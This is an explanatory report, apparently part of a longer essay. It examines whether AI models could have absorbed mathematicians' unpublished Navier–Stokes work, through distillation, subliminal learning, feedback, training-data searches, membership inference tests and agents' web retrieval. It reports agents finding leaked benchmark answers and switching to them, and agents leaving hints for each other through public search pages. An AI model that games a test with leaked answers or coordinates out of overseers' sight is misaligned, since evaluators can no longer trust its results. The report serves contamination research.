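None of these experiments involved new knowledge. The student model already had the concept of a cat, and the training only made it favor cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the transfer of a single direction in the model's internal activity, which works like a constant push toward one topic. Such a push might make a model favor one approach to a problem over another, but it could not convey a new argument.

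In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on anything more complex. They used a small random network with 420 parameters to create an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others, so it could not have been in any model's training data. A teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the function. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed all digits and all words connected with the task, then trained a student from the same base model on the filtered text.

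R² measures the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. A simple linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned more about the function than a linear formula captures. But this was the best of three attempts. On the other two random functions, the students scored slightly below the linear formula.

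At each position, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which hold much more information than the single token the teacher wrote. A student that trained only on the written text scored 0.00. It learned the format of the answers, four numbers separated by commas, but not their content.

Existing skills passed from teacher to student more easily. The same researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on the plain text of those answers improved at letter counting from 27% to 60%, while the teacher scored 95%. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

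In a dispute over a proof, it therefore matters how close the model already was to finding the disputed step. If it could already find the step some of the time, distillation on unrelated text might conceivably make it do so more often, as with letter counting. If the step was new to it, the random function is the better comparison, and even the best result there was partial. Nobody has shown a proof idea passing through unrelated text. In practice, a developer that wants a model to be better at mathematics would train it on mathematics, where a teacher model can write the idea down.

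Timing further limits these routes. OpenAI began training its new internal model 13 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained their Euler proof. For the decisive step to reach the new model through another model's output, the drafts would have had to reach the teacher model, which would then have had to write new material that reached the student, all within about three weeks. The pair's general direction had been in their sessions for much longer, so it had more time to reach the new model this way.

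### Benchmark answers

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and try to keep the answers out of the training data. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can still pass on information about the test. If the teacher was trained on the test, the practice problems it writes may resemble the test questions with the names and numbers changed. A student trained on them will score higher than it should, and an n-gram search, which looks for matching word sequences, may find no overlap between its training data and the test.

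Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could do this on purpose, and their altered copies show that it would work for short texts. An honest developer could do it by accident if it buys or generates practice problems without knowing what the teacher was trained on. In an extreme case, the letter-counting student's score more than doubled even though its training data never mentioned counting. That student gained a real skill, but one that has absorbed test answers may do no better on new questions.

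When a company says its model solved a problem without having seen a solution, the claim also depends on what all of that model's teachers had seen.

### Ratings, rewards and the choice of a checkpoint

Users can also shape a model by rating its answers, choosing between two versions, or accepting one suggested edit and rejecting another. A developer may turn these choices into rewards without adding the user's own text to the training data.

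Two experiments show that choices and scores can carry information by themselves. The first setup, called logit-linear selection, starts from an existing collection of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Nobody writes anything new. For each pair, a model computes

w = [log P(preferred | prompt, s) − log P(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log P(preferred | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

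where s is a hidden instruction such as "You love owls". A high w means that the instruction makes the preferred answer look even better relative to the rejected one. Researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them. Feng and colleagues confirm that students can pick up the hidden preference this way, although it disappears under some training settings.

Tang and colleagues had the student write all its own training text. The teacher, which had a preference for bears, only supplied its probabilities for each next token, and the student adjusted its own toward them. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. When the researchers left animal names out of the scoring, the effect dropped sharply, so much of it came from the teacher giving extra probability to words like "bear" in places where the student had written something else.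 Those probabilities don't appear in the training text, so an investigator who read all of it would have missed them.

Real user feedback carries much less information than this. A thumbs-up carries at most one bit, so 1,000 of them carry at most 125 bytes, far too little to hold a proof. But if a model considers eight approaches to a problem equally promising, three bits are enough to single out one of them. However, feedback from two mathematicians would be a tiny fraction of all the feedback a company receives, so it would have little effect unless the company gave expert feedback extra weight or trained separately on advanced mathematics.

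A developer could pass on more of a user's work by turning a session into a training task. If a conversation contains a lemma and a proof that passed a computer check, the lemma makes an attractive exercise because the same kind of check can reward correct proofs automatically. A model that practices on the lemma will learn to prove it, even if the user's proof never appears in the training data. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did this with the work in the three disputes.

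The choice of a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, conveys even less information. Picking one checkpoint out of 16 conveys at most four bits about the test used to choose it, but it can still inflate the score. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 100 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance will typically move each score by about five points, and the best of the ten scores will average about 58% if the checkpoints' errors are independent.

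OpenAI switched to newer checkpoints during the Navier–Stokes work. If it chose them by how well they did on the problem, the choice carried information about the problem, but it would have carried information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work only if the test drew on their drafts.

### What a company could learn from counting conversations

A company could do the bulk analysis that Howarth described in *Science* without training on any conversation. It might only sort conversations by topic and count them to plan its products. In an invented example, a company's weekly statistics include a category for blowup in fluid equations, and only two accounts fall into it. In July, both accounts are used mostly to ask why estimates fail, and in late August mostly to get help checking a long proof in Lean. The statistics contain no names or mathematics, but anyone who looked at them could guess that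 somebody was about to finish a proof. The company could avoid this by hiding every category with fewer than, say, 50 users.

Such a chart would influence a model through people. Staff might decide to try the problem, commission practice problems in that area, or tell agents which approach to try first. A setting that governs only training would not prevent this. This route is possible but has not been documented.

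### What each route can carry

The entries below for near-copies and unrelated text come mainly from experiments. Most of the others are inferences from how the routes work. The last column also uses *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which approximately recovered a teacher's hidden instruction from its number sequences, even when students had not picked up the preference.

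| Route | Topic | Direction | Key step | Wording | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies and fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough overlapping copies | The copies themselves, which an exact search can miss |
| Distillation on related text, including practice problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | The teacher's outputs, and records of what the teacher had read |
| Distillation on unrelated text | Possibly | Possibly | Not shown | Not shown | Statistical patterns in the teacher's outputs |
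| Ratings and rewards | Yes | Yes | Only if the task or scores contain it | Very unlikely | Logs of ratings, tasks and scores; the training text can look clean |
| Choice of checkpoint | Barely | Barely | No | No | Test scores and the record of which version the developer chose |
| Aggregate analysis of conversations | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | No | Internal charts, database queries and staff messages; nothing in the training data |

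## Testing whether a document was in the training data

Searching the training data for a disputed document is much easier than inferring from a finished model's behavior whether the document was there. Thom and Mestre have to rely on the models' behavior, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data.

### Searching for shared word sequences

Developers already run such searches, mainly to keep benchmark questions out of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search that indexed every run of eight tokens in the questions of 208 benchmarks, then checked each training document against the index. Rare runs counted for more than common ones, and short questions had to match more closely than long ones. In the most contaminated dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. An investigator could run the same search with a disputed draft in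 place of the benchmark questions.

Interpreting a match requires knowing how many consecutive tokens two unrelated texts might share by chance. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) indexed the Pile, a public training collection of 334 billion tokens. For each position in a text, their tool finds the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the Pile. In 500 documents from after the Pile's cutoff date, these runs averaged fewer than five tokens, and the longest was 66. The researchers estimated that without copying, almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be new.

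The Pile's creators set aside some documents for testing, so these should have been absent from the training data. Of those checked, about 14% shared a run of 100 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were there in full. A developer can therefore sincerely believe that it kept a document out of training when a copy got in from another source.

A shared run of 100 tokens is strong evidence of copying, but both texts may be quoting a third. One model in the same study reproduced 64 tokens of a software license that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. An investigator should therefore remove all quotations of published work from a draft before searching for it.

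Some searches measure the proportion of matching runs instead of the longest one. For runs of 13 tokens, the statistic is

η = (13-token runs in the document that also occur in the training data) ÷ (all 13-token runs in the document)

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to find documents that a family of open models had not trained on, and accepted only those with η below 20%. No candidate passed from either a collection of preprints or a collection of mathematical proofs and code. The candidates came from outside the training set, so a search using this threshold would have flagged technical documents that the models never trained on.

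All these searches miss paraphrases and translations. "The velocity grows without limit in a finite time" and "the flow blows up after finitely many seconds" have no three words in a row in common, though a mathematician would read them as the same claim. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training collection in 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can escape a text-overlap search and still inflate a model's score. Finding a match is therefore much more informative than finding none.

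### Searching for the same meaning

To find paraphrases, an investigator can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

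*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of the open Olmo models for duplicates of benchmark questions. For each question in two programming benchmarks, the researchers reviewed 100 of the closest training texts and decided which were the same problem in other words. Most questions had at least one such duplicate, even though duplicates made up a tiny part of the data. The standard filters removed few of them. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers stopped at 100 texts per question.

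In a dispute over a proof, an embedding search would mostly return papers on the same topic. Two papers about blowup in fluids can have similar embeddings even if their arguments are entirely different. It would make more sense to search for the disputed key step alone and have a specialist read the closest matches. If the search finds nothing, the step may still be in the training data in a form whose embedding is far from the query's, such as a computer-checked proof in Lean with no explanatory text.

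### Asking the model to complete the text

With only the model, the simplest test is to give it the beginning of the document and see whether it writes the rest. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain when a success is convincing. Suppose the tester tries P different prompts, and U different continuations would be about equally plausible. A model that never trained on the document would then produce the right continuation with a probability of at most roughly

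P ÷ U

If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence that a particular document was in its training data, because it is the only likely continuation. A newspaper article could continue in so many ways that there is almost no chance of a model matching its next 50 tokens by coincidence, even if a tester tries thousands of prompts.

A successful completion still does not prove that this particular file was in the training data, since the near-copies studied by Liu and colleagues can produce the same completion. But it does show that the wording got in somehow, which most of the other tests cannot show.

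A model's failure to complete a document is very weak evidence that the document was not in its training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a statistical test to pick the 1,000 documents that seemed most likely to be in a small model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each document correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest of the 713, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so a completion test would have missed all of them.

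### Measuring how predictable the text is

A membership test looks for a fainter trace. Training makes the training texts more probable under the model, so documents in the training data (members) tend to be easier for it to predict than similar documents that were not (non-members). The usual measure is the loss. For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_N,

loss(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) presents the simplest version of the test, which counts a text as a member if its loss falls below a threshold. The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A page of stock phrases can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and an unusual proof can have a high loss even if it did.

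One common correction, called Zlib, divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that a repetitive text gains no advantage from its repetition. Another is Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. It ignores the easy tokens and averages over only the least probable ones:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ_{t in E} log p(x_t | x_<t)

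Here E is the set of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and training on the text would have raised them. If a text has ten tokens and k is 20, the score is the average log probability of the two least probable tokens. If their log probabilities are −6 and −4, the score is −5. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that a later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts for how probable the alternatives to each token were.

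The strongest tests compare the model with reference models, some of which trained on x and some of which did not. They then compute a likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p(observed loss | trained with x) ÷ p(observed loss | trained without x)

Suppose that models trained on a draft have an average loss of 2.9 on it and other models average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the disputed model's loss is 2.9, the average for models trained on the draft, the likelihood ratio Λ is still only about 1.6. This kind of test works equally well for easy and difficult texts because it compares different models' losses on the same draft. But it requires training many models, and the tester has to know roughly how the developer trained the disputed one.

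All of these tests also need the model's token probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many commercial services provide probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. This is a problem for Min-K%, which relies mostly on the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

### Why many reported successes were illusory

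Researchers usually rate a membership test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Hayes and colleagues note that several earlier papers reported values of about 0.8 on large language models.

Most of that success came from the choice of documents. A widely used test set called WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. The best published test caught 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried the same task without a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each article, and it caught 94.7% of the members at the same false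 alarm rate. Checking only the latest date mentioned in each article caught 52.3%.

The results were similar on all eight test sets examined, including some whose creators had tried to remove such differences. One test set compared preprints from February 2023 with preprints from March 2023. GPT-4 came out that March, and many papers carried the label of a conference with a deadline that month. The March preprints were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or the conference label.

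Differences in topic cause the same problem. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) applied a loss-based test to a set of general questions and a set of programming tasks, neither of which the model had trained on. The test separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.908, which would have looked like excellent detection if one set had been labeled as training data. Comparing an unpublished fluid dynamics draft with papers from other fields could produce an equally high score even if the draft had never leaked.

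*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner comparison. Some open developers shuffle their training data and publish both the order and copies of the model saved during training. For each saved copy, the texts it had already been trained on are members and the later texts are non-members, so the split between them is random. Classifiers given only the text did no better than guessing here. Six published membership tests, run on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, also did no better than guessing.

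### What the best tests achieve now

The tests behind these negative results may simply have been too weak. Hayes and colleagues checked this by training more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They compared each model under test with 128 reference models, which takes far more compute than most researchers have. For models that went through the training data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70.

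Repetition made documents much easier to detect. Training a small model once on a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.62. Training it twice on half the dataset, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.74. Documents from late in training were easier to detect than those from early on, and longer documents tended to be easier than short ones. But changing only the random order of the data could flip the verdict on a single document.

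In the completion experiment, half of the millions of documents in the pool were in the training data. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 287 were not. Even the highest scores therefore favored membership by only about 2.5 to 1, which is weak support for an accusation.

Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests that need less compute on open models with up to 32 billion weights, after matching members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. The tests worked better on larger models up to 13 billion weights, but improved little more at 32 billion. Without the matching, the AUC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib by 0.31, so subtracting a fixed amount from every test's AUC would not correct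 the bias.

The type of text mattered even more. Among the more effective tests, the average AUC was 0.86 on purpose-built collections of mathematics problems and 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Some tests were almost perfect on the newer Olmo 3 models for one of the problem collections, a set of grade-school word problems. A research draft, with its long explanations and irregular layout, is probably closer to the web pages.

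Detection is even harder for data from post-training, the stage when a company would be most likely to use its customers' conversations. Zhang, Liu and Wei put an open model with 7 billion weights through three kinds of post-training on more than 2.5 million examples. The best of 12 detection tests had an average AUC of 0.529. Much of the difficulty comes from the scale of the training. In a smaller experiment, Min-K% scored 0.80 when the model had trained on 10,000 examples and 0.50 when it had trained on 100,000. A test that works in a small experiment may therefore fail on a commercial model.

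### Why a membership test cannot prove an accusation

A better test would not remove the main objection, which Zhang, Das and colleagues raise. To accuse a developer, one needs to know how often the test would give the same result if the developer were innocent. For a document x, that false positive rate is

FPR = probability that the test flags x, given a model trained without x

Estimating it would require retraining the model many times without document x. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and the retraining would be enormously expensive even for the developer.

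Testers usually estimate a test's false alarm rate by running it on other documents that are certainly not in the training data. This gives the rate for those documents, which may differ from the rate for the document in question. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example in which one document gets a very low loss from half of all models that never trained on it, while every other document gets a high loss. A test that treats low loss as evidence of training would raise no false alarms on the other documents, so its error rate would appear to be zero, even though its false alarm rate for that one document is one in two.

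A model could easily predict an unpublished proof well without having trained on it. If the proof is clearly written and follows the notation of well-known papers, the model may predict it better than other new drafts because it has trained on those papers. A developer could offer this explanation whether or not it was true, and no one could refute it from the score alone.

### Random variants and canaries

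Authors who plan ahead can get around this by choosing part of the text at random before anyone could train on it, and later checking whether the model favors the chosen version over the alternatives.

Suppose an author writes a sentence that mentions a first name, a town and a color, with ten options for each. That makes 1,000 variants. The author picks one at random, publishes it, and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the author computes its loss on all 1,000 and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the published variant comes first,

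p = 1/1,000 = 0.001

and if it comes fortieth,

p = 40/1,000 = 0.04

Here p is the probability of a rank at least this good if the model had no exposure to the published variant. For rank k among N variants, the false positive rate is at most k/N. A model without that exposure may rank some names and towns above others, but its ranking doesn't depend on the author's random choice, so the published variant is equally likely to land anywhere in it. The author doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train a second model.

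With p = 0.04, one author in 25 would get a result this strong by luck if nothing had leaked. An author who tests ten separate documents and reports only the best result has a 34% chance of finding one this strong even if none leaked (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The author should therefore choose the documents and models before testing, or report every attempt.

The random part must also stay out of other people's writing. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have got "Leo Osborne" instead of "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because many other people have written about him. The researchers therefore recommend a canary, a meaningless random string that nobody would quote, such as one hidden in a web page's code where only an automated crawler would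 collect it.

A good rank for a canary is strong evidence that the string was in the training data, but it does not show that the model learned anything from the surrounding text. A poor rank is weak evidence against training, since one appearance of a short string may not change the model detectably. A developer might also delete the canary when removing passwords and account keys from user conversations, but keep all the mathematics.

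A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The author's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and slightly favors the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will slightly favor them too. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. One research group's drafts could never make up that much of a commercial model's training data.

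### Testing a whole dataset

The same logic works for datasets whose items could appear in any order. If a benchmark's creators shuffled its questions before publishing them, the published order is no more likely than any other random order to get the lowest loss from a model that did not train on the file. A tester can put all the questions into one long text and compare the model's loss on it with the losses for 999 new random orders. If the published order has the lowest loss of the 1,000, p is again 0.001.

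This order test fails if the creators sorted the questions by date or difficulty, because a model might assign that order a higher probability even if it never trained on the dataset. It also misses a dataset that the developer reshuffled before training. It doesn't work on a single proof, because the steps of a proof have to come in a sensible order.

Dataset inference combines the scores of many texts by the same author or publisher. A drop in loss too small to detect in one article may show up in the average over hundreds. The tester compares published texts with similar ones that the developer could not have obtained, such as a newspaper's unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, which may make it easier to predict. Other people may also have quoted or discussed the published article, so the model could have learned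 its content from them.

The second objection is weaker when the disputed text was never public. But the tester then needs comparable drafts that the developer never had, and Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all of theirs into Codex. They could write new drafts, but they have since read OpenAI's announcement, and later work tends to differ from earlier work in style and content, as the articles in WikiMIA did.

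### Comparing old problems with fresh ones

Another approach avoids token probabilities altogether. If a model trained on the answers to a published set of problems, it should do better on them than on new problems of the same kind. The statistic is the difference between the two scores:

gap = accuracy on old problems − accuracy on fresh problems

The fresh problems may be harder, so it helps to measure how much a second model, which had no access to the old problems, drops from the old set to the fresh one, and to subtract that from the suspected model's drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspected model solves 90% of the old problems and 75% of the fresh ones, while the comparison model solves 80% and 78%. The drops are 15 and 2 points, which leaves 13 points unexplained by difficulty. With 100 problems in each set, chance would typically move that figure by about eight points,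 so this difference would not be conclusive.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used fresh problems to investigate reports from several research groups that Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, got better at mathematics through reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or wrong. The gains appeared on well-known benchmarks and seldom carried over to other families such as Llama. The paper concluded that those benchmarks were probably in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and it introduced a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length for a fair comparison.

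A positive result from this test suggests that a model has trained on the problems, their answers or close variants, but doesn't show which. A null result is hard to interpret if training on the old problems taught the model a method that works equally well on the new ones. The test also needs many comparable problems, so it can't be used on a one-off such as the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Problems used in reinforcement learning

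Reinforcement learning leaves a different trace because the model learns from its own attempts at a problem and never trains to reproduce a written solution. Its loss on that solution therefore may not fall. Tao and colleagues tested this by adding known problems to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-weight models. The loss and Min-K% tests did about as well as guessing.

They proposed a test called Self-Critique. The tester asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. At each token of both answers, the tester computes the entropy

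H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is low when the model is almost certain how to continue. If the two answers have very similar entropy patterns, the model has probably fallen back on the same line of reasoning, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it practiced on the problem. The average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other.

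That improvement has not held up at larger scale. In Zhang, Liu and Wei's experiment, Self-Critique scored about 0.50 on the model trained with reinforcement learning. *LaRA* (2026) instead looks for signs of contamination in the activity of a model's internal layers, which only someone with the model's weights can examine.

Training on a document may show more clearly in a model's accuracy than in the probabilities it assigns to the text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on part of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. After training, the model solved 17.0% of the problems it had practiced on and 8.8% of the others. The gap had been less than one percentage point before training. Membership tests based on likelihood still found little sign of which problems the model had practiced on. The estimate of the 8.2-point gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence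 interval from about 1 to 16 points.

If a company had turned a lemma from a user's conversation into a training exercise, a membership test on the user's written proof would probably miss it. Checking the company's list of training exercises would work much better than testing the model.

### One private draft

A single unpublished draft is close to the worst case for these tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that the signal from one example is easily diluted when the model trains on it only a few times among huge amounts of similar text, and that a paraphrased document can keep its sensitive information while no longer matching the original. Detection is slightly more likely for someone whose drafts went through many versions, because the repeated passages act a little like repeated training on one text.

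The greater difficulty is that nearly all of these tests measure wording, while the disputes are over ideas. A model could learn the key step of a proof from another model's explanation, yet predict the original draft no better than any other paper on the subject.

A rank test cannot solve this problem, because there is no set of 1,000 equally good ideas to rank the real one against. An author can choose a name or a string of digits at random, but not the key step of a proof, since most alternatives would not work.

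Outsiders could not run the tests on the model that matters most, because OpenAI used an internal model, in more than one version, for the Navier–Stokes work. Buckmaster could not have learned anything definite about that model by testing a public one. A more promising check would be for OpenAI, or an auditor with access to its records, to search all the training data added after the disputed step first appeared in the drafts. The search would have to look for passages with the same meaning as the step, and include practice problems and data derived from Codex sessions. Specialists would then have to compare any matches with the papers that were already public.

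## Checking what the system read while it worked

To find out what OpenAI's agents read while they worked on Navier–Stokes, an investigator needs a record of everything that entered their context. Even a complete search of OpenAI's training data could not show this. A developer can keep such a record, so this part of the investigation can be much more direct than testing a finished model.

### How web pages enter the context

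*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps an agent usually takes to search the web. The agent first sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of addresses with short extracts. It then opens some of the pages and pulls out the relevant parts. All this text goes into the model's context, where the model reads it before choosing what to do next. The search results need checking as well as the opened pages, because a two-line extract can be enough to reveal a direction.

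A model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, does not prevent this. A model with a June cutoff can read a page posted in September. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore separates this problem from training-data contamination and notes that it can affect even a test that came out after the model.

### Answers that agents find during a test

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves the answer during a task meant to test its reasoning. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured it in three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every web address the agents retrieved and flagged those that pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site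 where people share datasets.

The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2 to 4% in GPQA. The originals of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the canary. In one case an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy, and switched to it.

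Agents did better on Humanity's Last Exam questions when they had found a copy, but those questions might also have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Since so few questions were affected, this changes the overall score by at most about half a percentage point. But a dispute over a proof involves only one question, so a single page could determine the whole result.

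Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination. The search results may point to the benchmark, a page may contain the question or the text it came from, or a page may contain both the question and the answer. They detected the first by matching addresses against known patterns, and the second by measuring the longest passage the page shares with the question. For the third, they used another model to judge whether the page gave the answer. On a benchmark with results checked by hand, the model identified 83% of the leaked answers with no false positives.

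On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, one agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 98% of those right. When the search results pointed to benchmark material but no page contained the question or answer, it got 84% right. When it found the question without the answer, it got 62% right, perhaps because those questions were harder.

An audit of the Navier–Stokes logs could look for similar levels: pages about the pair's project, pages that suggest forcing, and pages that contain a key step of the proof. The last would be the hardest to detect automatically because, unlike a multiple-choice answer, a proof step can take many forms.

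Even if the logs contain a leak, it may not have affected the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check of its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The check flagged 11 answers that a group of agents had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. They may not have needed the leaks for those eight, or they may have found other leaks that the block missed.

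### Why the date of a stored copy matters

OpenAI's agents read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers on September 7, two days after the agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof, so the agents could not have found the released papers. They could have found something earlier, such as a talk abstract, a draft on an unprotected server, or a social media post about the rumor.

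Whether that was possible depends on the date of the copy, which OpenAI's announcement does not give. A copy from June could not contain anything about the August results. But some systems save each page when an agent first requests it, which keeps the copy nearly as current as the live web. The investigator would then need the date each page was saved.

Filtering search results by date is less reliable. Han and colleagues tried restricting the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. The filter relied on each page's date information, so it could let through pages that had none. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search, so both older and newer pages had probably helped. A page's owner can also change its text without changing its date. The best evidence is therefore a copy of the text the agent received, saved at the time.

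Such a record could also support a company's defence. If the logs show that agents opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers shortly before they turned to forcing, a shared source becomes a much better explanation.

Agents can also accidentally leave hints for one another online. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an example from Anthropic's work on BrowseComp. Some commercial websites automatically create a public page for every search query. Agents had entered parts of their reasoning as queries, and later agents found the resulting pages. One of them correctly worked out that other agents had run searches for the same puzzle.

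These pages can reveal a hypothesis or a way of dividing up the problem even if they don't contain an answer. A research team's own agents could in principle publish such hints about its unfinished work without anyone on the team noticing. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the three disputes.

### First Proof

The First Proof project shows how hard it is to keep useful material off the web, even for mathematicians who are trying to. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had proved all ten results but not posted the proofs, and they kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

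They had also tested questions on commercial models beforehand, with chat sharing for training switched off. They knew that OpenAI would still keep the chats for 30 days, and they read its terms as allowing it to keep them longer after removing the link to the author. OpenAI later could not rule out this same kind of de-identified data in the Navier–Stokes case.

Three of the ten questions turned out to have useful material online:

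- For the first, the mathematician Martin Hairer had once posted a short sketch of a proof on his homepage. A model quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.
- The ninth was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024.
- For the tenth, a model gave a faster method than the one its author, Tammy Kolda, had prepared. She had not thought of the main idea herself. She then searched for it in the field's standard terms and found it in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited.

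Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the answers to the ninth and tenth questions were correct in the team's own tests. Both had close precedents. The models could not fill in the gaps in the sketch for the first question.

The best answer to the ninth question gave a proof that differed from Kileel's, and it came from a prompt that told the model not to search the web. If the model did not search, its log would contain no retrieved pages, and any help it got from the 2024 paper must have come through training. The absence of retrieved pages in the log would therefore not have ruled out the paper's influence.

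*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organizers were stricter. They asked contributors not to discuss candidate problems with any AI system unless the provider had agreed to keep no data. They dropped two candidates after preliminary tests. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and a model searching for the other found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves on fresh cloud machines and published the logs.

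Even so, one of the ten final problems had a very close precedent. Richard Schwartz contributed a version of a problem about paper Möbius bands that he had solved in an earlier paper. He changed the setting so that nobody could just apply his published theorem, and said beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his earlier proof into the new setting. Several solutions followed his phrasing line by line and reused his terms and letter labels without citing him.

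Those labels are better evidence of influence than the overall method. Many people might discover the same method, but they would rarely choose the same four letters for the same four objects. A specialist comparing two disputed proofs could look for other arbitrary choices, such as an unusual order of lemmas, an unnecessarily large constant or the same mistake. A model can easily remove such traces by rewriting, so their absence is weak evidence against influence.

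### Prompts, memory and file histories

A prompt can carry information even if it contains no document. The First Proof prompts stated that each question had an answer, which nobody knows about a truly open problem. Some problems in the second batch revealed more. Schwartz's problem gave the value of a certain limit, √3, and asked for a proof, while another asked only whether a certain space can shrink to a point.

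A prompt for Navier–Stokes could ask the agents to settle the problem, or more specifically to prove version C, in which a smooth force causes blowup. A third prompt could ask for version C and also tell them to start from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work and make the forces smooth. The third prompt would cite only published papers, but it would convey the whole direction that Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen in private. If someone wrote it after hearing about their work, a search for their drafts in the agents' context would find nothing.

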